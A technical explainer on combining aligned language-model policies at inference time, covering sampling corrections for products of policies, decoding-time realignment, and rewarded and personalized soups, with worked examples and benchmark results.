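In Theorem 1, Shi and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that the response with the highest pooled score is the most likely one under the reference model among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The proof sets the threshold at that response's weighted reward. The score is the reference model's probability times an increasing function of the weighted reward, so any response that met the threshold and was more likely under the reference model would score higher.

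This guarantee is weak because the reference model's most likely response also satisfies it, with that response's weighted reward as the threshold. The theorem also concerns the best of all possible responses, which a token-by-token search may not find. Shi and colleagues write that greedy search reduces performance only slightly, but do not prove it.

A small change to the example makes greedy search fail. Suppose both policies assign probability 0.52 to *a* and 0.48 to *b*, while the reference model assigns 0.48 to *a* and 0.52 to *b*, then splits each evenly between two continuations. Greedy search starts with *a*. But every response that starts with *b* is more likely under the reference model than the greedy response (0.26 against 0.24) and has a weighted reward about 0.35β higher, so the greedy response does not satisfy even the theorem's weak condition.

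Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token from a distribution over whole responses may reduce performance. They suggest that energy-based methods, which use gradients to search for a whole response, could help. They also say that their method does not yield a policy to sample from, so they could not directly measure its KL divergence from the reference model. Instead, they offer example responses as evidence that it stays close to that model.

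Beam search solves the modified example. With K = 2, the program keeps both a and b after the first step. After the second step, the score is 0.24 for responses that start with b and 0.156 for those that start with a, so the program returns a response that starts with b. These scores are products of the policies' own probabilities, so the ranking of finished responses is exact. The search can go wrong only by discarding a good response before it is finished.

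Logit mixing normalises probabilities at each step. Scoring with those probabilities would give 0.26 for the responses that start with *a* and 0.24 for the others, so even an exhaustive search would return the wrong answer. Sequence labelling researchers call this problem label bias. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) explains that beam search appears to let such locally normalised models revise earlier decisions, but their ability to do so is often very weak.

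Even with the right scores, beam search works only if the beam is wide enough to keep the better opening until the disagreement appears, which may be hundreds of tokens later. It also returns a single response, so it cannot reproduce the variety of the pooled policy.

### Sampling from the pooled policy

At each step, logit mixing divides the product of the policies' next-token probabilities by ρ, the sum of that product over the vocabulary. In the original example, ρ is 1 at the first token, 0.6 after *a* and 1 after *b*. Multiplying a response's probability under logit mixing by all its ρ values gives its unnormalised pooled score. The program can calculate each ρ during generation, so it can measure the error in a finished response without computing any look-ahead factor.

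When the coefficients are positive and add up to 1, ρ is never above 1, so exact sampling is possible. The program generates a response by logit mixing, keeps it with a probability equal to the product of its ρ values, and otherwise starts again. In the example, it keeps 60% of the responses that start with a and all of those that start with b, so 37.5% of the responses it keeps start with a, which is the correct share.

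This method is called rejection sampling, and its drawback is that it can take many attempts. The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the sum of the unnormalised pooled scores. A step in Shi and colleagues' proof of their bound on imperfect training shows that this sum is at least e^(−C), where C is an upper bound on each KL(π_ref‖π_i) over whole responses. The average number of attempts is therefore at most e^C, but this bound can be very large for long responses.

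Importance sampling generates a batch of responses, keeps them all as candidates, weights each by the product of its ρ values, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. *Diffusion Language Model Parallel Decoding via Product-of-Experts Bridge* (2026) points out that rejection sampling gives exact samples, while importance sampling only approaches exactness as the batch grows.

Sequential Monte Carlo makes the same correction during generation. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply it to products and other combinations of language models. For a product, it works as follows:

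1. The program starts a set of partial responses, called particles, each with an importance weight of 1.
2. It extends each particle by one token using logit mixing and multiplies the particle's importance weight by ρ.
3. When the importance weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to them, and makes them equal again. Promising particles get copied and poor ones disappear.
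4. When every particle has finished, it picks one in proportion to its importance weight.

If four of eight particles in the example start with a and four with b, their total importance weights after the next step are 2.4 and 4, so the chance of picking a response that starts with a is 37.5%. Chan and colleagues show that the procedure approaches the pooled policy as the number of particles grows. With few particles, however, it can correct only for differences that have already appeared between the policies. If every surviving particle has the same opening by the time the policies start to diverge, the procedure has no other opening to favour.

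*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) uses another method, Metropolis–Hastings, to sample from modified distributions over a single model's responses. The program repeatedly proposes a new response and either accepts it or keeps the old one, with probabilities chosen so that the samples follow the right distribution in the long run. This can be slow. Arzhantsev and colleagues timed a Metropolis–Hastings method that raises a single model's probabilities to the fourth power, which amounts to multiplying four copies of one policy. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it took 115 minutes per programming problem, compared with 3 minutes for their own token-by-token method, which targets a somewhat different distribution.

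### How large is the difference in practice?

In a small experiment with GPT-2, Chan and colleagues show a large difference between combining probabilities token by token and combining them over whole completions. They gave the model two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to look for people who are both physicists and authors. They scored 200 generated completions twice, once with a product normalised at every token and once with a product of whole-completion probabilities. Token-by-token scoring gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Many sentences can begin with "a", so that token is likely under both prompts even when the completions that follow are not.

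As a check, they asked for a physicist and author in a single prompt. The whole-completion scores correlated with the model's probabilities under that prompt at 0.958, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which was not statistically significant. However, the test used one pair of prompts, chosen to have few good answers in common, and a model from 2019.

The differences were smaller for accuracy on practical tasks with newer models. In one task, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 sorted words alphabetically using two different prompts. The better prompt alone and a token-by-token product of the two were both correct 26.2% of the time, and sequential Monte Carlo with 10 particles was correct 28.5% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the token-by-token product and sequential Monte Carlo overlap slightly. Across the tasks, accuracy with products tended to rise over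 the first few particles and then stay level beyond about 10. On multiple-choice questions, combining prompts did not improve on the better prompt.

A related test combined prompts by taking the smaller of the two probabilities instead of their product. With 10 particles, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the program replaced poor particles with copies of better ones. The gain over token-by-token mixing therefore came mostly from the importance weights, which suggests that simple importance sampling may be enough for short outputs like these.

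The correction is practical when the models share a vocabulary. When Llama-3.1-8B generated structured data, each response took 0.33 seconds with the model alone, 1.93 seconds with token-by-token mixing and 4.62 seconds with 10 particles. When the vocabularies differed, Chan and colleagues had to combine the models byte by byte, and each response took 76 to 155 seconds with 10 particles.

Arzhantsev and colleagues found that mixing one token at a time made almost no practical difference. In their method, a model reasons about a problem several times, then writes one answer using the product of the next-token probabilities that follow from each line of reasoning. They compared this with a sequential Monte Carlo version on programming problems, using Qwen3-8B, four lines of reasoning and eight particles. Both versions produced a program for 62 problems. The two programs were identical for 41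 problems and differed only in variable names or imports for 15, and the researchers judged that the other six pairs used the same logic. The importance weights became uneven enough to trigger replacement of particles 2.74 times per problem on average, but this mainly affected the wording of the code.

Both teams mostly combined a model with itself, under different prompts or after different reasoning. Four attempts by one model at the same problem often lead to the same program, so the distributions being multiplied differ little in substance. Policies trained for helpfulness and harmlessness can give opposite responses to the same request, which is closer to the physicist and author example. Neither team tested such policies, so the size of the error for them is uncertain.

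### Estimating the look-ahead factor

Another approach is to train a value function, a model that predicts from a partial response how well the finished one will score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) multiplies a baseline policy's next-token probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of these predictions, one per objective. *MAVIS* (2025) also learns a separate value model for each objective, aiming to solve the token-level problem.

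Whether adding up separate values solves it depends on what they measure. For a KL-penalised objective, the exact value V_i of a partial response is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r_i/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing it. The optimal policy for r_i multiplies the reference model's next-token probabilities by exp(V_i/β). Putting a weighted sum of these values in the exponent therefore gives exactly the same result as logit mixing. The correct value for the weighted reward is

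V_w = w₁V₁ + … + w_nV_n + β log F

so the sum leaves out the look-ahead factor, however accurate the separate value functions are.

Value functions that predict the plain average reward add up correctly, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) trains one value function per objective on the rewards of finished responses and uses them to choose among several sampled continuations. But an average over the reference model's responses estimates the reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response, whereas the combined policy will write it.

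Value functions are also hard to train well. According to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), a reward for whole responses gives noisy signals when applied to partial ones, while sampling several tokens ahead takes a lot of computation and gives estimates that vary widely. The paper proposes training the predictions along a response to match the final reward in aggregate, rather than each matching it separately. A model trained to predict F itself would correct the right quantity, but F changes with the coefficients, so the model would need either retraining for each new balance or the coefficients as an input.

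Averaging the product of the ρ values over a few continuations, each generated by logit mixing, gives an unbiased estimate of F without training. Doing this for every candidate token would be very slow, but most tokens may not need it. Papagiannis and colleagues built a decoder for programming problems that looks a short distance ahead only when the model is uncertain about the next token. It did best in 16 of 18 settings, measured by how often at least one of several attempts passed the tests. Their decoder uses a single model and estimates whether the program will work, but the same selective approach could estimate F at the few points where the choice of token commits the response to a disputed course.

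## How does decoding-time realignment vary the strength of a single alignment?

Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment (DeRa) mixes the logits of one aligned policy with those of its reference model. Because there is only one reward, the mixture changes the strength of the alignment rather than the balance between objectives. To check the theory directly, a developer can train a policy with one penalty, use mixing to imitate a policy with another penalty, and then compare the imitation with a policy trained with that second penalty.

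### From one penalty to another

Since dividing β by λ has the same effect as multiplying the reward by λ, the rule for combining policies, applied to one policy π_β with coefficient λ, gives the optimum for the penalty β/λ:

π_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) · π_β(y)^λ

DeRa approximates this one token at a time by sampling from

softmax[λ · h_aligned + (1 − λ) · h_ref]

where h_aligned and h_ref are the two models' logits. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, as an infinitely strong penalty would, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned policy. If training used β = 0.1, a λ of 0.5 imitates a penalty of 0.2, and a λ of 2 imitates a penalty of 0.05.

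Suppose the reference model's logit for "Sorry" is 1 lower than its logit for "Sure", and the aligned policy's is 1 higher. If these are the only two options, the probability of "Sorry" is 27% at λ = 0, 50% at 0.5, 73% at 1 and 95% at 2. When λ is above 1, the coefficient on the reference model is negative, and the mixture extrapolates past the aligned policy in the direction that training moved the logits.

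Extrapolation also magnifies training errors. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and, because of a flaw in training, one in ten thousand under the aligned policy. A sensible token rises from 50% to 60%, and the probabilities of all other tokens shrink in proportion. The nonsensical token's probability is only about 1% at λ = 2, but it reaches 47% at λ = 3. An exactly optimal aligned policy would raise a token's probability a hundredfold only if the token led to much higher rewards, but in a real policy the rise may have nothing to do with reward.

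### Comparisons with retrained policies

Liu and colleagues first used a reward that a program can compute exactly. They fine-tuned T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarise news articles, then trained it with PPO at β = 0.1 to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. Summaries of that length scored 0, and all others scored −1. As λ increased, rewards rose for both the mixtures and the policies retrained at β/λ, and the two had similar rewards and summary lengths.

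The mixtures also reproduced the drop in summary quality that a weak penalty causes. A policy can earn the full length reward by copying the article and cutting it off after 45 tokens. When PaLM 2, a much larger model, judged the summaries, both the mixtures and the retrained policies won fewer comparisons with the reference model as λ rose.

The second test, which was closer to real alignment, used T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. Starting from a policy trained at β = 0.1, Liu and colleagues tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained a policy at each penalty. PaLM 2 compared the models' summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained policies had similar win rates, even well above λ = 1. Both did better with a λ above 1 than at 1, so the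 mixtures correctly indicated that the original penalty was too strong. For a policy trained with DPO, the mixtures suggested a stronger penalty instead.

The mixtures and retrained policies agreed less on another measure. Liu and colleagues took pairs of summaries that people had already ranked and checked how often each model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. The results were close at small λ, but the gap grew as λ increased. Win rates depend only on what a model usually writes, and two models can win equally often with different summaries. The ranked pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this measure also depends on the probabilities of text that neither model is likely to write.

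These results support the theory in a favourable case, because a policy usually agrees with its own reference model about most tokens.

Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to reduce hallucination (unsupported claims added by a model). They trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments for and against a proposal as prose without adding anything. In their example about cancelling student debt in bankruptcy, the mixture at λ = 0.011 added a claim about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it used only the supplied arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word, with stray characters in between. The example shows that λ controls the behaviour, but it doesn't include a retrained policy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether training with a penalty of 0.02 would have produced the same garbled text.

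### Choosing a penalty for Zephyr-7B

Mixing roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to find a promising penalty, then retraining once at that value. (Averaging the two models' parameters avoids the cost, but performs worse.)

They tried this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and scored the mixtures on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The original policy (λ = 1) scored close to the best, and λ = 0.5 scored almost as high. Alignment had made the model much worse at mathematics, so they retrained it at β = 0.2, a stronger penalty that would keep it closer to the reference model.

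| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | TruthfulQA (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Original policy, β = 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained policy, β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The retrained policy recovered 73% of the lost accuracy in mathematics and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The six-benchmark average includes both tests but not MT-Bench. The sweep over λ had tested mixtures only on conversation, so the improvement in mathematics confirmed a prediction about the penalty rather than an earlier measurement.

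### Later tests

Liu and colleagues (2024) retrained only small policies for these comparisons, with at most 7 billion parameters. Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison with retrained image models in *DeRaDiff*. They adapted the method to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, and mixed the two models' predictions at each step. They trained the image model SDXL at six penalties between 500 and 10,000 and used each version in turn to imitate the others.

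For λ between 0 and 1, the average error on PickScore, a reward model for images, was 0.15% of the average score. But the retrained models also barely differed in score. Those trained with penalties from 2,000 to 10,000 all scored between 0.2308 and 0.2313, and mixtures based on the 2,000 version had errors of up to 0.0003. So the test could show only that mixing did not visibly hurt scores in this range.

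Extrapolation was less accurate. Retraining with the penalty reduced from 2,000 to 1,000 left the score almost unchanged at 0.2314, while the mixture at λ = 2 scored 0.2296. At a penalty of 500, the retrained model scored 0.2273 and the corresponding mixture scored 0.2243. Mixing was more useful for weakening an alignment. The model trained at 500 had overfitted its reward, and mixing it with the reference model at λ = 0.25 recovered much of the detail and style of images from the model trained at 2,000.

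For language models, extrapolation can have a quite different effect from training with a weaker penalty. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied DeRa with λ = 2 to policies trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge model prefers a policy's answers to a baseline's, mixing raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 45.5% to 58.0%. The original policy's penalty was 0.01, so the mixture should have imitated a policy trained with a penalty of 0.005. But when they trained the same model at that penalty in a separate experiment, its win rate was only 46.7%.

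A likely explanation is that neither policy was close to the optimum for its penalty. A short training run with a low learning rate can end before the penalty has much effect, and halving the penalty then changes little. In that case, extrapolation resembles training for longer. It does not reliably improve results, since the win rate rose from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 15.6% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

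Direct evidence supports the comparison with longer training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the log-probabilities of most tokens change roughly linearly during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Extrapolating the logits from two saved stages of a training run gave an average accuracy of 46.7% on mathematics and programming, compared with 44.8% for actual further training, which had become unstable in its later stages. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same extrapolation during training to estimate where the policy is heading.

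Developers can also train a new model to match an extrapolated mixture. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), a student trained this way on several specialists of its own size outperformed all of them in mathematics and programming. But λ is hard to choose because, according to *REOPD* (2026), a single value can amplify extreme differences at individual tokens and needs tuning for each training setting.

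In *D^2-OPD*, Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) attribute part of the problem to using one λ for every token, which moves some next-token distributions much further than others. They instead limit the KL divergence between the extrapolated distribution and the aligned model's at each token. By their bound, a limit of 0.1 would keep the probability of the nonsensical token in the earlier example below 9%, compared with 47% at λ = 3. They use the limit to construct training targets, but a program could also apply it during generation because it requires only next-token probabilities.

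### An adjustable control inside one model

DeRa needs two complete models in memory. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, put both policies into one network. They copy the model's first layer and insert the copy in front of the original, with some parameters set to zero so that the new layer initially passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this new layer with DPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 2% of the parameters.

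During generation, the text takes two paths through the network. One includes the new layer and produces the aligned logits, and the other skips it and produces the reference logits. The program mixes the two sets of logits using λ, as in DeRa. The paths share almost all their parameters, which saves memory, but each needs separate computation and a separate cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens.

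At λ = 1, the method did about as well on Arena-Hard as training every layer. It scored 24.4% compared with 26.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 45.1% compared with 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of changing λ depended on the model and the skill.

| λ | Arena-Hard, Llama (%) | Arena-Hard, Qwen (%) | MT-Bench second turn, Llama | MT-Bench second turn, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama (%) | GSM8K, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
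| 0 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 6.43 | 7.01 | 57.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 30.5 | 7.03 | 7.53 | 60.1 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 45.1 | 7.13 | 6.70 | 60.7 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 29.8 | 50.8 | 7.31 | 5.94 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 7.04 | 5.58 | 54.7 | 65.5 |

Qwen's second-turn score fell steadily as λ rose above 0.5. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user asked it to list the car colours in order, it ignored the puzzle and ranked colours by general popularity. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. An extra round of supervised fine-tuning on longer conversations raised the second-turn score at λ = 2 from 5.58 to 7.06. Changing λ during the conversation worked better still, giving a score of 7.71 with λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second.

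The follow-up paper, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, applies the design to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The added layer learned to answer with little reasoning, so raising λ shortened the responses and reduced accuracy. A negative λ, which pushes the model away from short answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests by nearly 4% over the original.

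The paper also proposes training a single model to match the mixture at a fixed λ, which takes less compute when only one setting is needed. The reference model, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 30.0% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the aligned version solved 37.5%. A model trained to match their mixture at λ = 1.5 solved 41.3%, while one trained at λ = 10 solved 29.6%, slightly fewer than the reference model.

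## How do rewarded soups and personalized soups average separately trained models?

Rewarded soups and personalized soups average the parameters of separately trained policies to get a single network. Averaging needs no further training, so a user can still change the balance between the policies. Training one model to match a mixture of logits also gives a single network, but it fixes the mixture in advance.

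### The rewarded soups recipe

The recipe of Rame and colleagues has three phases:

1. **Training.** The developer runs reinforcement learning once for each reward, always starting from the same fine-tuned network. This gives parameters θ₁, …, θ_n. Only the reward differs between runs.
2. **Selection.** The developer draws many sets of averaging coefficients a₁, …, a_n, which are zero or positive and add up to 1. For each set, the developer forms the network a₁θ₁ + … + a_nθ_n and scores its outputs on validation data with the user's own reward. The set with the highest score wins.
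3. **Inference.** The winning network answers new prompts alone.

The averaging coefficients a_i need not equal the coefficients w_i in the weighted reward. If the user can state w_i but has no validation data, the simplest choice is a_i = w_i. In an image captioning test, both this choice and the search on validation data came close to the best average available.

The selection phase requires generating and scoring outputs but no further training. The training runs are independent, so a developer can do them on different machines and add an objective later by training one more policy.

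### Linear mode connectivity and Pareto optimality

Rewarded soups depend on two hypotheses, which Rame and colleagues treat as working assumptions to test by experiment. Write R_k(θ) for the average of reward k over the responses of a network with parameters θ. The first hypothesis is that, for every reward k and every set of averaging coefficients,

R_k(a₁θ₁ + … + a_nθ_n) ≥ a₁R_k(θ₁) + … + a_nR_k(θ_n)

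In words, each reward of the averaged network is at least the average of the separate networks' rewards. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Earlier research defined it for a single measure. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) defines two networks as connected if, for every weighted average of their parameters, the resulting network's accuracy is at least the same weighted average of their accuracies. Rewarded soups need the inequality to hold for all the rewards at once, including those that a given network never trained on.

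Suppose a helpful policy scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and a harmless policy scores 1 and 3. The hypothesis requires that averaging their parameters equally produce a policy that scores at least 2 on both. That is a modest requirement, because picking one of the two policies at random for each prompt would also give a mean score of 2 on both. But averaging parameters does not average outputs, so the averaged network could easily have scored far below 2.

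The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front. For every Pareto-optimal network θ, there are averaging coefficients such that

R_k(a₁θ₁ + … + a_nθ_n) = R_k(θ) for every k

This is a much stronger claim. Suppose the equal average in the example scored 2.2 on both objectives. The first hypothesis would hold for that average, but the second would be false if retraining on the weighted reward could produce a policy that scored 2.5 on both. When the second hypothesis holds, there is an optimal average for each weighted reward a user might choose, and no other policy can score higher on that reward, though the hypothesis doesn't specify which average it is.

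Averaging models with a single set of coefficients for the whole network may not be strictly optimal. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) points out that giving each layer its own coefficients may produce policies that no single set can reach.

### Summaries, answers and captions

In their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They then used PPO to train low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. For summarisation, one reward model measured completeness and the other faithfulness to the source. They trained one policy with each reward model, averaged the two policies' parameters in different proportions, and compared the results with policies retrained on several weightings of the two rewards.

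On both news articles and Reddit posts, the averaged models scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as linear mode connectivity requires. Their front also passed through the point that retraining with equal coefficients reached. The researchers compared whole fronts by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better.

| Task | Area for averaging | Area for retraining |
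|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Retraining did better on news, where the area for averaging was about 8% larger. On Reddit, averaging did better by about 1%, which could easily be chance variation between training runs. In a separate calculation of the average reward over all possible preferences, retraining needed many more than two runs to match the two-run soup.

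The averaged networks still wrote coherent text. For a news story about mobs in Malawi killing suspected vampires, the network with 40% weight on faithfulness and 60% on completeness wrote that mobs had killed nine people and that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared parts of the country no-go zones. The faithfulness policy alone wrote only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. The summaries' perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds a text, moved smoothly between the two specialists' values. However, these policies trained on outputs of only 16 to 32 tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about long responses.

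The same method gave fronts above the straight line for answers to technical questions, for film reviews and for a general assistant, each with two reward models. For the assistant, Rame and colleagues also trained four policies on four reward models and averaged them equally. They conclude from a chart of the four rewards that averaging can balance more than two. But all four reward models judged the same thing, how well a response answered the question, and three of them were versions of one architecture, DeBERTa. An equal average is also only one of many possible weightings. The test therefore shows that four policies can be averaged into a working model, but it provides little evidence about four objectives that conflict.

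Captioning was a more demanding test, with five rewards that each compare a caption with human-written ones in a different way. For example, BLEU1 rewards precision in single words, while ROUGE rewards recall. The starting network had already been trained on CIDEr, and further training on CIDEr had not helped, so the starting network was used as the fifth network in the average. An equal average of the five beat the starting network on every measure except CIDEr, which is unsurprising given its earlier training.

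Averaging still worked well after longer training, which could have moved the policies too far apart to average. The researchers doubled the number of passes through the training data, from two to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. They also repeated the captioning runs for BLEU1 and ROUGE with a second random seed. The scores varied somewhat, but the averaged models stayed above the straight line.

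The captioning experiments also gave direct evidence against strict Pareto optimality. When Rame and colleagues added a network retrained on an equal weighting of BLEU1 and ROUGE to the soup, the front improved, so averaging only the two specialists had missed some better policies. They suggest retraining a few policies at different reward weightings and then averaging between them when the budget allows.

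Averaged models also stayed above the straight line in generating images, answering questions about images, and teaching a simulated humanoid to run. Averaging also allowed a trade-off between finding small and large objects in pictures.

Averaging did best when the rewards were similar. It clearly beat retraining for BLEU4 and ROUGE, which tend to rise together, but did worse for BLEU1 and METEOR, because training on METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, it beat retraining for two measures of beauty but did worse once the researchers added a third reward for avoiding unsafe images. That reward tended to be higher for lower-quality images. *VC-Soup* (2026) likewise reports that directly merging models trained on inconsistent values causes interference and worsens alignment. This is a serious limitation because people mainly want an adjustable balance when objectives conflict.

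### How widely does connectivity hold?

Linear mode connectivity does not hold between networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues attribute its success between fine-tuned networks to their shared pre-training, which keeps them close together. *Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this explanation. The team pre-trained language models of 1 billion parameters on different amounts of text, then trained copies of each on different kinds of data, such as mathematics and instructions. The averages of the copies performed better when the shared pre-training was longer.

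*Self-Soupervision* notes that researchers know of only a few kinds of training differences that leave networks connected, including different random seeds, hyperparameters and rewards. For rewards, *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) also provides evidence from outside language. It averaged two versions of a motion-generation model, one tuned for adversarial scenarios and one for realistic ones, and found that the averages scored above the straight line between the two versions' scores.

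A change of training algorithm may matter more. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems with several algorithms and averaged pairs of the resulting models. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct final answer a higher probability. The loss changed steadily between a supervised model and one trained with an offline form of GRPO. They report a sharp barrier, a region where performance collapses, between a model trained with DPO and one trained with RIFT, a method that resembles supervised training.

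Their numbers do not clearly show a barrier, however. A barrier usually means that the loss between two models is higher than the loss of either one, but here the loss rises along the path from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64, which is the loss of the DPO model itself. The measure is also unfair to the DPO model, because it uses the probability of giving the answer immediately after the question, while the DPO model reasons at length first. That model solved the most problems. DPO also used a learning rate ten times smaller than the other methods, so the algorithm may not explain the difference. A developer who wants to average policies from different algorithms should therefore test the averages' answers directly.

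The same study shows that two networks can be connected even if training moved their parameters in quite different directions. Two supervised runs that differed only in random seed changed the parameters in directions with a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the averaged network had almost the same loss as the two original networks.

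No complete theory explains these results. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers who merge models usually rely on the linearity without explaining why it holds. In their experiments, most parameters changed roughly linearly during reinforcement learning. This helps explain why a developer can average two stages of one training run or extrapolate from them, but it does not show that averaging models from two runs with different rewards works equally well.

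### Better ingredients for the average

Two later methods keep the averaging but change how the separate policies train. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) averages the policies every m steps during training. Each policy then continues training on its own reward, starting from that average.

If m equals the full length of training, this is a rewarded soup. If m is 1, it amounts to retraining on the weighted reward, at least for plain gradient descent, because all the policies take each step from the same point and the average of their steps equals one step on the weighted reward. Values in between let the policies specialise for a while but stop them from drifting far apart.

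When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to summarise Reddit posts using three rewards, the ordinary soup had an average score of 0.473, compared with 0.453 for retraining. Averaging every 40 steps in a 160-step run raised the score to 0.485. The comparison favours both averaging methods, because Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of averaging coefficients and kept the one with the highest average reward. Repeated averaging is less flexible than the ordinary soup, since the coefficients used during training affect every policy.

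In *Bone Soups* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues instead train each policy on a blend of the rewards. They might train one policy on 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the other on the reverse. The averaging coefficients then have to account for the blends. For a target of 60% helpfulness, the average combines 75% of the first policy with 25% of the second, because 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A target of 90% would require 150% of the first policy and −50% of the second, so the method has to extrapolate when a user cares almost entirely about one objective.

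On helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2 7B, this method raised the area under the front from 1.06 for a rewarded soup to 1.24, where larger is better because the area is measured from a poor point. This agrees with the earlier finding that a retrained policy improves a soup of captioning networks. But Xie and colleagues also moved their averaged models further from the reference model, by an amount chosen on validation data, so the blended rewards may not account for all of the gain. The method also makes it harder to add an objective later, because the existing policies were not trained on the new reward.

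### Personalized soups

Jang and colleagues applied averaging to preferences about how a model should write. They started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and defined three pairs of opposed preferences:

| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
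| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with full background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

A simulated user picks one option from each row, which gives eight combinations.

To create training data, a larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote responses to 10,000 prompts to suit a given preference, and GPT-4 chose the response that fit it better. The reward models also learned to rank these responses above neutral and negative ones. PPO then trained one policy for each of the six preferences. For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, the method averages the parameters of those three policies.

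Personalized soups differ from rewarded soups in two ways. They don't search for the best coefficients, because each preference is either included in the average or left out. They also never average two opposed policies, since no user asks for answers that are both concise and exhaustive. This avoids the most difficult case for averaging, but some combinations still conflict. For example, it is hard to write an answer for a child that leaves out no background information.

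The strongest competitor, Prompted-MORL, was a single policy trained on all eight combinations. Its prompt stated the user's three preferences, and its reward was the average of the three preference scores. The other baselines were the starting model with and without the preferences in its prompt, a model given ordinary training on general preferences, and a model given supervised training on responses that GPT-4 had selected.

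GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the methods in pairs. For each pair of responses, they judged which one better fit each of the three preferences, and the response that won on more preferences won the comparison. The win rates below are averages over the five opponents, excluding ties.

| Method | Win rate, GPT-4 (%) | Win rate, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.04 | 42.36 |
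| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.57 | 46.71 |
| Prompting with the preferences | 51.68 | 44.74 |
| Supervised training on selected responses | 52.99 | 52.20 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 |
| Personalized soups | 55.23 | 55.29 |

GPT-4 ranked personalized soups first, while the human judges preferred Prompted-MORL. In direct comparisons with Prompted-MORL, personalized soups won 53% of the time according to GPT-4 and 44% according to the human judges.

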